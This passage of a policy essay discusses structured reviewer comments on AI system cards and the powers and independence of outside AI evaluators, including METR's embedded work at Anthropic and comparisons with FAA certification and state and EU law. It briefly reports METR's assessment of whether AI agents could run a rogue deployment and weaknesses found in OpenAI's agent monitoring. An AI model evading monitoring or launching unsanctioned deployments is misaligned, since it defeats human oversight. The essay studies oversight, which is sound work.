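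6. Everyone dates and digitally signs their entries. A signature lets readers check who wrote an entry and whether anyone has altered it since. Later entries add to earlier ones and never overwrite them.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised several kinds of "selector" in its 2017 Web Annotation model, each a way to point a comment to a passage. A text position selector counts characters from the start of the document, so if someone inserts a 200-character sentence on page 1, every later pointer lands 200 characters too early. A text quote selector stores the exact words and a little of the text on either side. It still works after that insertion but fails if someone rewrites the quoted words. That failure is useful because a reviewer needs to look again at a passage that has changed.

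Even careful authors need the permanent identifiers. *Defeater Cards*, a 2026 proposal for recording doubts about safety cases, includes an example about a drone that has to detect other aircraft. The disputed claim is labelled G1.2 in the text but C3.2 on the card, where the wording is also slightly different. A program could treat these as two claims, although a person will guess that they are the same.

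Several existing formats could hold the comments. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for listing software components. SPDX now has an AI profile, with fields for a model's training, limitations and test measures, and it allows review notes on any element. CycloneDX can include a model card and signed annotations, and since version 1.6 it has also had a structure for claims, with fields for evidence, counter-evidence and reasoning. For test results, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, logs the model, the settings and the score on every question for each run.

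So a developer would not have to invent much. Deciding what to put in the fields is harder. SPDX's "decision threshold" field, for example, is for the cut-off used to calculate a measure, not the result that would have stopped a release.

### Finding the claims in an existing card

Outsiders can add some of the missing structure themselves. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues inferred the requirements that the claims in OpenAI's August 2025 card seemed to address. A specialist in AI safety practice and a specialist in machine learning collected the claims separately, then settled their differences with a third expert in meetings that took about ten hours over three weeks. The process produced 74 claims and 22 requirements.

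They then propose drawing each argument as a justification diagram, a method earlier researchers had applied to model cards. It builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a "warrant" is the reason evidence supports a claim. For the claim about leaks of personal information, OpenAI's effort was better data filtering, and the outcome was better performance than earlier models. A diagram makes it obvious that the argument lacks a warrant explaining why improving on them is good enough.

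At least six of the 22 requirements have the same gap. GPT-5 meets them if it matches or improves on previous models in areas such as jailbreaks, false statements and flattery, so a developer could meet all of them with a model that was still unsafe.

Khuu and colleagues also found that OpenAI made far more claims about some requirements than others. Of the 74 claims, 29 concern the requirement about biological and chemical capabilities, and one concerns the requirement that "GPT-5 shall be fair". A reviewer can use these counts to decide where to look, but they are a poor measure of safety, since even 29 claims would be weak support if each were weak. Several requirements also depended on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a layer of comments attached only to the system card would miss part of the argument.

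### A card for each doubt

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a structured format for the objection itself, which they call a defeater. They reviewed 46 publications on safety cases and related subjects and drew up 16 criteria for recording defeaters. Each card has an identifier, version, date and status, followed by six groups of fields covering what the doubt attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when it arises, where in the system it applies and how the developers are dealing with it.

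The drone example shows what the extra fields can add. The drone combines radar, a camera and signals from other aircraft, and its safety case was based on the assumption that three sources were more reliable than one. According to the card's "why" field, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. That explanation would be absent from a one-line objection such as "unless the sensors fail". The three-camera landing system has much the same weakness.

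But a complete card can still be unclear. This one describes delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, but lists no delay above two seconds. A reviewer would have to ask which number was wrong.

Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on the drone and on a molecular program made of DNA, and published twelve more cards covering seven safety-critical systems. These examples show that people who understand the method can fill in the cards, but not that the cards help reviewers find more faults or developers answer them better. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers fill a safety case with minor doubts they can easily answer and leave out the serious ones.

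They would record contributors' expertise but not their names, to protect privacy, whereas the National Academies require the reviewer's name. To judge whether a review is independent, a reader needs to know at least who employs and pays the reviewer. An organisation's signature could show this without naming individuals.

### Language models as reviewers

A layer of review comments would take little human effort to produce if language models could write them. Reviewers do need help. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may spend so much effort finding the argument that they comment mainly on its presentation.

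Yu and colleagues gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) arguments that engineers had written about medical, automotive and computing systems. Each model checked, in rising order of difficulty, whether a reader could follow the links from claims to evidence, whether the structure had errors such as circular reasoning, whether the wording was complete and unambiguous, and whether the argument was convincing. The researchers also compared three styles of instruction: a plain request, a request with step-by-step guidance, and the same guidance with a worked example. In the guided versions, the model had to identify the faulty element, describe the problem and suggest a remedy, which is most of what a sidecar comment needs.

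DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found real problems, but they sometimes invented others or made comments too general to help. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

All four models are now old. Claude's review of Anthropic's August report made specific, checkable criticisms, which suggests that newer models can do much better. The measures are a more lasting limitation. Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review could do well on all three and still miss the most important fault. A better test would plant known faults in a safety case and count how many each model found, as well as how many nonexistent faults it reported.

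### METR's finding as a full record

Some reviews that could supply comments for a sidecar layer are already public. Anthropic released an internal review and METR's review alongside its pilot sabotage report in 2025. In its later review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR quotes the passages it disputes and labels each objection by type and severity. METR had to identify the report's main claims itself because Anthropic had not marked them.

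METR's finding about the miscounted survey answer is a good test case. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent. Five people first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Four then settled on "Unlikely", but one never answered the question directly.

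| Stage | Chance below 50 per cent | Another answer, or no direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 (69 per cent) | 5 |
| After the follow-up | 15 (94 per cent) | 1 |
| As the report counted them | 16 (100 per cent) | 0 |

Here is the finding in sidecar form. The record number, file fingerprint, status label and signatures are invented, and the rest comes from METR's review and Anthropic's report.

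| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | RR-2026-02/017 |
| Document | Anthropic, Risk Report: February 2026. A fingerprint calculated from the file identifies the exact version. |
| Place | Section 3.4, evidence table, internal model use survey, results column |
| Exact words | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." |
| Claim affected | Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research and development in key fields. |
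| Comment | One participant never answered the question directly, but the summary counts that person as a "no". |
| Type and severity | Adequacy of information; significant issue |
| Evidence | Anthropic's correspondence with METR (not public) |
| Suggested correction | One participant gave no direct answer. After follow-up, the other 15 put the chance below 50 per cent. |
| Developer's answer | For Anthropic to complete. METR expects a correction. |
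| Status | Correction expected, not yet verified |
| Dates | Sent to Anthropic on 27 April 2026; published on 8 May 2026 |
| Signed | METR |
| Correction verified by | |

Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum score on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on the survey answers of these 16 people.

Putting the numbers beside the comment also lets a reader question METR's priorities. The follow-up changed the count by four, and the missing answer changed it by one. METR rated the follow-up a minor issue because it saw no sign of strong pressure on the staff in the summaries it received. Another reviewer might want to read the messages themselves. Anthropic had disclosed the five first answers in its system card for Opus 4.6 but omitted them from the risk report's summary, so a link between the two documents would have helped.

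Correcting the count would not fix the survey question. If all 15 people privately put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have had to choose "Unlikely". METR raised this problem separately, and it would need its own record, attached to the question instead of the reported result.

### What happens when the report changes

Suppose Anthropic publishes a new version of the February report with METR's wording. The new file has a different fingerprint, so a program marks every record for checking. The text quote selector cannot find the old sentence. A position selector would still point somewhere, perhaps to the middle of another row. The permanent identifier of the survey result still leads to the right place, so METR can compare the sentences, sign the last field and close the record. The record keeps the original wording, so a later reader can see what was wrong.

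If Anthropic deleted the survey instead, no pointer would work. The record should stay open because the claim would have lost its main evidence.

METR wrote its updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the count, and said in the summary that it had no issues with the presentation of the evidence. It moved the original finding to an appendix, along with a smaller finding that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest", although staff had considered only "modest" improvements to the tools around the model. METR explained this openly, but someone who opened only the updated review could think Anthropic had already made the correction. In a sidecar layer, the finding would stay beside the sentence, marked as unverified, until someone had read the new text.

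A program could also follow the links to find what else the change might affect. The survey result supports the claim about automated research, which supports the "very low" risk rating, so the program could flag both the claim and the rating for another look. A flag would not mean that either was false, and METR still agreed with the rating.

A reviewer then has to decide which comments to carry into the next report. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research. That made METR's objection that AI could speed up research dramatically before automating all of it more important. The miscounted answer concerns only the February survey, so it need not be carried forward. Copying every open comment would fill the new report with old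 issues, but starting afresh would drop METR's objection, which matters most.

### How much of the review function the layer restores

The layer helps most in meeting the condition that objections be recorded and answered. The LessWrong reviewers' criticisms of the claim about biological weapons could appear next to that claim, and readers could see whether Anthropic had replied. Rejected objections would also stay visible, which no developer's change log currently ensures.

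It would also make evidence easier to trace, at least when the evidence is public. The record above refers to private correspondence, so readers can only rely on METR's account of it.

Identifiers help less with vague claims. "GPT-5 shall be fair" is no more definite with an identifier, but a reviewer can attach the question "fair by what measure?" to it, and everyone can see how long the question goes unanswered.

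The layer also cannot make an objection delay a decision. A developer can release a model with a hundred open comments unless a rule from outside the software forbids it. QinetiQ signed even though the Nimrod's fire hazard had an identifier and was marked "open".

A busy layer might even make things worse. Imagine a system card with 400 claims, ten of them seriously flawed. A language model that catches eight of the ten, but also objects to a tenth of the sound claims, produces

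8 + 39 = 47 comments,

so only about one in six is worth having. By the thirtieth, the developer's staff may be answering on autopilot. Severity labels help, if the reviewer assigns them well. It might help more to make each reviewer, human or machine, state what would change if the comment were right. "The rating might rise from very low to low" deserves an answer sooner than "this sentence could be clearer".

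The total can also mislead outsiders. A developer that had closed 46 of those 47 comments could announce that it had resolved 98 per cent of them, even if the last was the only one about a serious danger. If a claim has no comments, five experts may have read it and been satisfied, or nobody may have read it. The layer should therefore let reviewers use the reviewer and date fields to sign a claim as read without objection, and should show which claims nobody has read.

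### Why the data needs reasons beside it

Reviewers cannot use comments to recover a reason that the developer never wrote down. Khuu and colleagues, working from outside OpenAI, listed a requirement that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework because too much of it could be dangerous, so the reconstructed requirement is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's purpose. The error may have been only a slip in wording, but three specialists had discussed the list for hours, and a sentence from OpenAI on why it ran the tests would have prevented it.

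The case for requiring prose is strongest where the data and the decision seem to conflict. In its February report, Anthropic states that Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on an internal suite of research tasks. It had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. A database would record only those two numbers, and a dashboard would mark the item red. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model was still far from being able to automate all of its AI research.

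That conclusion may well be right. Passing the limit meant only that this test could no longer rule the ability out, and staff had described weaknesses that the test might not capture, such as managing a vague task for a week. But the 0.6 limit came from the judgement of the person who designed the tests. A reviewer needs a written explanation of why Anthropic trusted the judgement of 16 colleagues over a limit it had set for this purpose, because a numerical field can't record the reason.

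So a structured card should have a few required fields beside each major claim, where the developer explains in ordinary sentences why the evidence is enough, what else it considered, and what result would have changed its conclusion. The explanation of why the evidence is enough should have its own identifier, so that a reviewer can accept a reported number but dispute what the developer infers from it.

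There are fair objections to this. Staff in a hurry will write only "based on expert judgement", just as someone could fill the rationale field in Paul and colleagues' format with "for safety". Lawyers may prefer wording that doesn't commit the company to anything. And a reason written after the decision may be a tidy explanation that had little to do with how the decision was made.

A program cannot fix any of these problems, but reviewers can attach a comment to an empty phrase more easily than to something missing. Dating the entries helps with the tidy reasons. If a developer signs an entry before a test, stating what it will conclude from a score above or below the limit, nobody can adjust the reasoning to fit the score. With such an entry for the 0.6 limit, a reader could tell whether Anthropic had always planned the survey as the next check or turned to it once the test no longer gave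 a reassuring result.

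## Who sees the evidence and who can stop a release

A developer can ignore an open comment unless somebody has the authority to make the release wait. Five choices decide whether a review binds anyone:

1. Who appoints the reviewer, and who pays?
2. What may the reviewer see?
3. Who may cut material from the published findings?
4. Does the review finish before the release?
5. Who can refuse to let the system into use?

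Publishing the evidence matters more when the reviewer cannot stop a release. An inspector who can refuse a certificate has little need to publish anything, but a reviewer who can only publish loses most of their influence if the company can cut the evidence.

### How the FAA delegates its checking

A US airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets the regulations. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so US law lets it delegate that checking to private individuals and companies.

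For decades the FAA chose individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, to approve particular kinds of data on its behalf. Under a 2005 rule, it began to authorise whole companies instead. A manufacturer with an organization designation authorization runs a unit of its own employees, who make findings for the FAA. The company picked and managed the unit's members, while the FAA supervised the unit as a whole.

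These employees are not independent in the sense used here, because the company that wants the certificate pays their salaries. But they know the aircraft better than anyone from outside, and they can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. The risk is that a manager with a deadline may put pressure on a colleague who objects.

After the two 737 MAX accidents, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms for airliners:

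- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit. A supervisor who interferes with a member's work for the FAA breaks the law.
- The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical feature, meaning one whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, until its own staff have checked the assumptions about how people will behave. Routine tasks are exempt. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds is the kind of thing they would now have to check.
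- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.
- Congress told the FAA to require an updated safety assessment for each significant change to an existing design, with realistic reaction times and documents in which a reader can trace what changed.

The law also set up an expert panel to examine these units. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, making interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

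Delegating certification work to a manufacturer's employees is tolerable mainly because the FAA can take the work back or refuse the certificate. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing's employees from issuing the final certificate for each new MAX, and it returned part of that job to them only in September 2025.

Even this power has political limits. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern system for ranking alerts to the crew, beginning two years later. Boeing had not finished certifying two new versions of the MAX by that deadline, so Congress lifted it for those versions in exchange for other safety improvements.

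### What the law requires of AI developers

California, New York and the European Union rely on documents that the developer writes, and they don't issue anything like a type certificate for an AI model.

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use and how they use outside assessors. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. A system card can contain this summary, so the law partly made an existing practice compulsory. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally, and must report any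 serious safety incident within 15 days.

SB 53 does not require outside review. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, and a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that affects security, provided they describe what kind of information they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law gives nobody the power to stop a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company doesn't follow its own framework.

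*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends California's approach of first making companies produce evidence. Legislators who act early risk locking in bad rules, while those who wait risk leaving people unprotected, and the guide presents this approach as a way to avoid both. That is a sensible reason to start with disclosure, but the duties to disclose are so far much more specific than the means of checking what companies disclose, and the guide itself calls for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

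New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. Outside review remains optional. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

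The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. For the most capable models, a signatory writes a safety framework and then a report on each model. It normally sends the report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time of release, and the public gets at most a summary. The report has to justify the company's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, which makes it more like a safety case than a system card.

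The code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. Since August 2026, though, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and tell a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €500 million, the maximum is

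0.03 × 500 million = €15 million,

while a company with $500 million faces at most $1 million for one violation in California. The Commission can therefore refuse, but only once the model is on the market. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Four companies and a silent exit

Outsiders have seen the most evidence under voluntary agreements. METR, which has done much of this outside review, did not always see itself as an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR called its first work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots and said that nobody should consider either model audited.

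METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored AI internally. The report covers whole companies rather than particular releases, so METR could examine models that the public had never seen.

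The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

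The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But any company could have left without public notice until it approved the use of its unpublished information. If six companies had joined such a project and two had left after bad findings, the published report could look the same as if only four had joined. The companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished information, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

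METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right as long as companies take part by choice.

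### Employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down and to let outside evaluators work inside them so that others could verify the slowdown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. To be publicly accountable without publishing dangerous or commercially sensitive details, Anthropic would show those details to evaluators, who would publish their evidence and reasoning.

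Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. The company gives them desks, equipment and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still redact some material, and Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* lists the categories in Amodei's proposal as security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

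Terms differed widely even among METR's projects in 2026:

| Published | Project | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| May | Frontier Risk Report | Redact its unpublished information, or leave silently before approving its use |
| 1 September | Test of Mythos 5.1 before release | Review and edit METR's summary, which METR then signed off |
| 20 October | Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | Veto publication or redact any part |
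| 5 November | Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | Redact any unpublished information |

Jurkovic and colleagues state at the top of the October review that Anthropic used neither power over it. That is reassuring about this review, though a reviewer who knows a veto exists may still write more cautiously.

The "proprietary" category could cover most of the evidence for any finding, good or bad, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is unpublished and could interest a competitor. Readers cannot check whether Anthropic cut something because it was secret or because it was embarrassing. Someone with no stake in the result could compare the original and the cut version and decide what should be removed, but under the terms Krywko describes, Anthropic decides.

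### The evidence missing from METR's November assessment

METR's assessment of research acceleration soon showed how much redaction can remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR describing its access, which included forecasts for a future model, as unprecedented.

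METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80 per cent.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could believe that the pace of progress had nearly tripled or had barely changed.

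METR had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it listed the subjects it could not discuss. It admitted that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

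METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Seeing that evidence might leave an outsider less sure, although Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a safety reason, since anyone worried about a race between AI companies should not want them to share shortcuts. A company could also give this reason to protect its lead. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest. The FAA already has that kind of access to manufacturers' confidential documents.

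In addition to the redactions, Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. The check covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR could report this but could not insist on the check. By contrast, an FAA engineer who lost access to test records could refuse to make the finding that depended on them.

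### Are embedded evaluators independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company and too small for the job, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The evidence of closeness is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

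METR tries to manage such conflicts. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but the case also shows how small the field is.

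Twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum had agreed that AI companies should use meaningfully independent evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between many of these organisations, AI companies, and charities whose donors have also invested in those companies. The head of one member, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman argues that readers would be suspicious if such a chain linked BP and Shell to an environmental inspector.

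There is good evidence from medicine that funding matters. A Cochrane review, to which Bak-Coleman links, found that drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies do. But a manufacturer that pays for its own trial is much more closely tied to the work than a donor who also owns shares. It is also unclear in which direction the donors' money would bias an evaluator. Many donors give because they fear an AI catastrophe, which might encourage an evaluator to exaggerate the danger. In November METR's judgement was less reassuring than Anthropic's public report.

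Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has the opposite weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that it said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would bring in

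$200 million / $70 billion ≈ 0.3 per cent

of that each year. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose the client, though the people doing the evaluations might not feel so secure. It also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a frightening report could hurt it in other ways. METR takes no fee, but it would struggle to do this work at all without the companies' cooperation.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk at the company soon have friends among the staff and find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called this setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same tension with the inspectors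 it stations at power plants, and moves them on after at most seven years. Evaluators at AI companies could rotate too, probably much sooner.

Most of these objections would also rule out the employees who make findings for the FAA, since the manufacturer pays them and they work near their friends. But those employees have a government agency behind them, which makes Gyges's point about authority the most serious objection. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors belong to a regulator, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic published terms that removed the veto over publication. METR is still there by invitation, though, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

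Anthropic says the evaluators' job is to make its own accountability easier to verify, and does not claim that they can replace a regulator. It accepts that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. METR regards the spring project as a step towards something that others could repeat under clearer rules. These are fair answers to the objection that embedded evaluation is useless, and METR has already told the public things about these companies that no system card contained. Neither organisation's position answers the objection that a company can carry on despite an unwelcome finding.

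### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The best evidence so far is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer and concerned a danger covered by AI companies' own safety frameworks. Casper and colleagues judged that 179 of the 211 met their criteria for significant risk.

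For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly. A change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access could count as a response, but only if the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case.

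The 86 per cent measures public silence, which is different from inaction. A company that quietly fixes a flaw counts as not responding. It may even have a good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement could show attackers where to look. Suppose that companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154. The real share of findings with a response would then be

(25 + 77) / 179 ≈ 57 per cent,

compared with 14 per cent if they had dealt with none. The public record fits either figure. The study would also miss changes that a company made before publication, such as Anthropic's revisions to its risk reports during METR's reviews.

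Even when a company responds publicly, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it fixed the problem. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but that METR had not verified this. On a European space project, someone would have to sign to confirm the correction. The Belfer study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot find out whether companies ignore evaluators, but weak evidence that companies do ignore them.

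### Ten working days before release

A finding is most useful before release, when the developer can still act on it without withdrawing anything. The 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 were not unusually short for Anthropic. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview two months after that. Here is how that pace compares with the time reviews take:

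| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| METR's access to Mythos 5.1 for tests before release | 10 working days |
| Average gap between Mythos releases, April to November 2026 | 72 days |
| METR's work on the acceleration assessment | 78 days |
| Outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case | About three months |
| From 15 July, the cut-off date for models in Anthropic's August report, to METR's review of its section on automated research | 113 days |
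| From Boeing's application for the 737 MAX to its certificate | Just over five years |

METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By the time METR reviewed the July models in November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed four days later. Reviews like these can correct the record and improve the next report, but they come too late to affect the release of the models they cover.

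A review can cover much less in ten working days. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own. More time alone might not have been enough. When Mythos 5 was given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June, it did too well for the results to set an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). METR would have needed to write harder tasks first. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of what Anthropic had told it.

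Embedded evaluators could help here, because they can watch a model during training and start with most of the background that a visiting evaluator has to learn. Six people may still be too few. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, since nobody else can check that role's work.

These numbers are based on a fixed pace of release. The FAA does not need to finish in 72 days, because the manufacturer has to wait for it. An AI evaluator with the same power could take as long as it needed to examine the evidence, but this would delay models that turned out to be safe.

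### The five choices compared

| Choice | Aviation (FAA) | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the reviewer? | The government employs FAA staff. Manufacturers pay their own delegates, and the FAA approves new ones. | The developer, if it uses outside reviewers at all | The developer, which must look for qualified and independent evaluators | Anthropic chooses them. It pays Accenture, while METR took no payment for its November assessment. |
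| What may the reviewer see? | Any certification document, on request | The public sees frameworks and summaries. The state also gets summaries of risk from internal use. | The AI Office gets a full report on each model, and the Commission can demand access to the model. | Internal tools, data and staff, much as an employee would |
| Who may redact? | Manufacturers can keep trade secrets from the public, but not from the FAA. | The developer, which must describe and justify the cuts | The developer, in the public summary | Anthropic, in set categories |
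| Does review come before release? | Yes | Not required | Outside evaluation normally does, but the AI Office need not approve the result. | Sometimes, and briefly |
| Who can refuse? | The FAA | Nobody | The Commission, after release | Nobody outside Anthropic |
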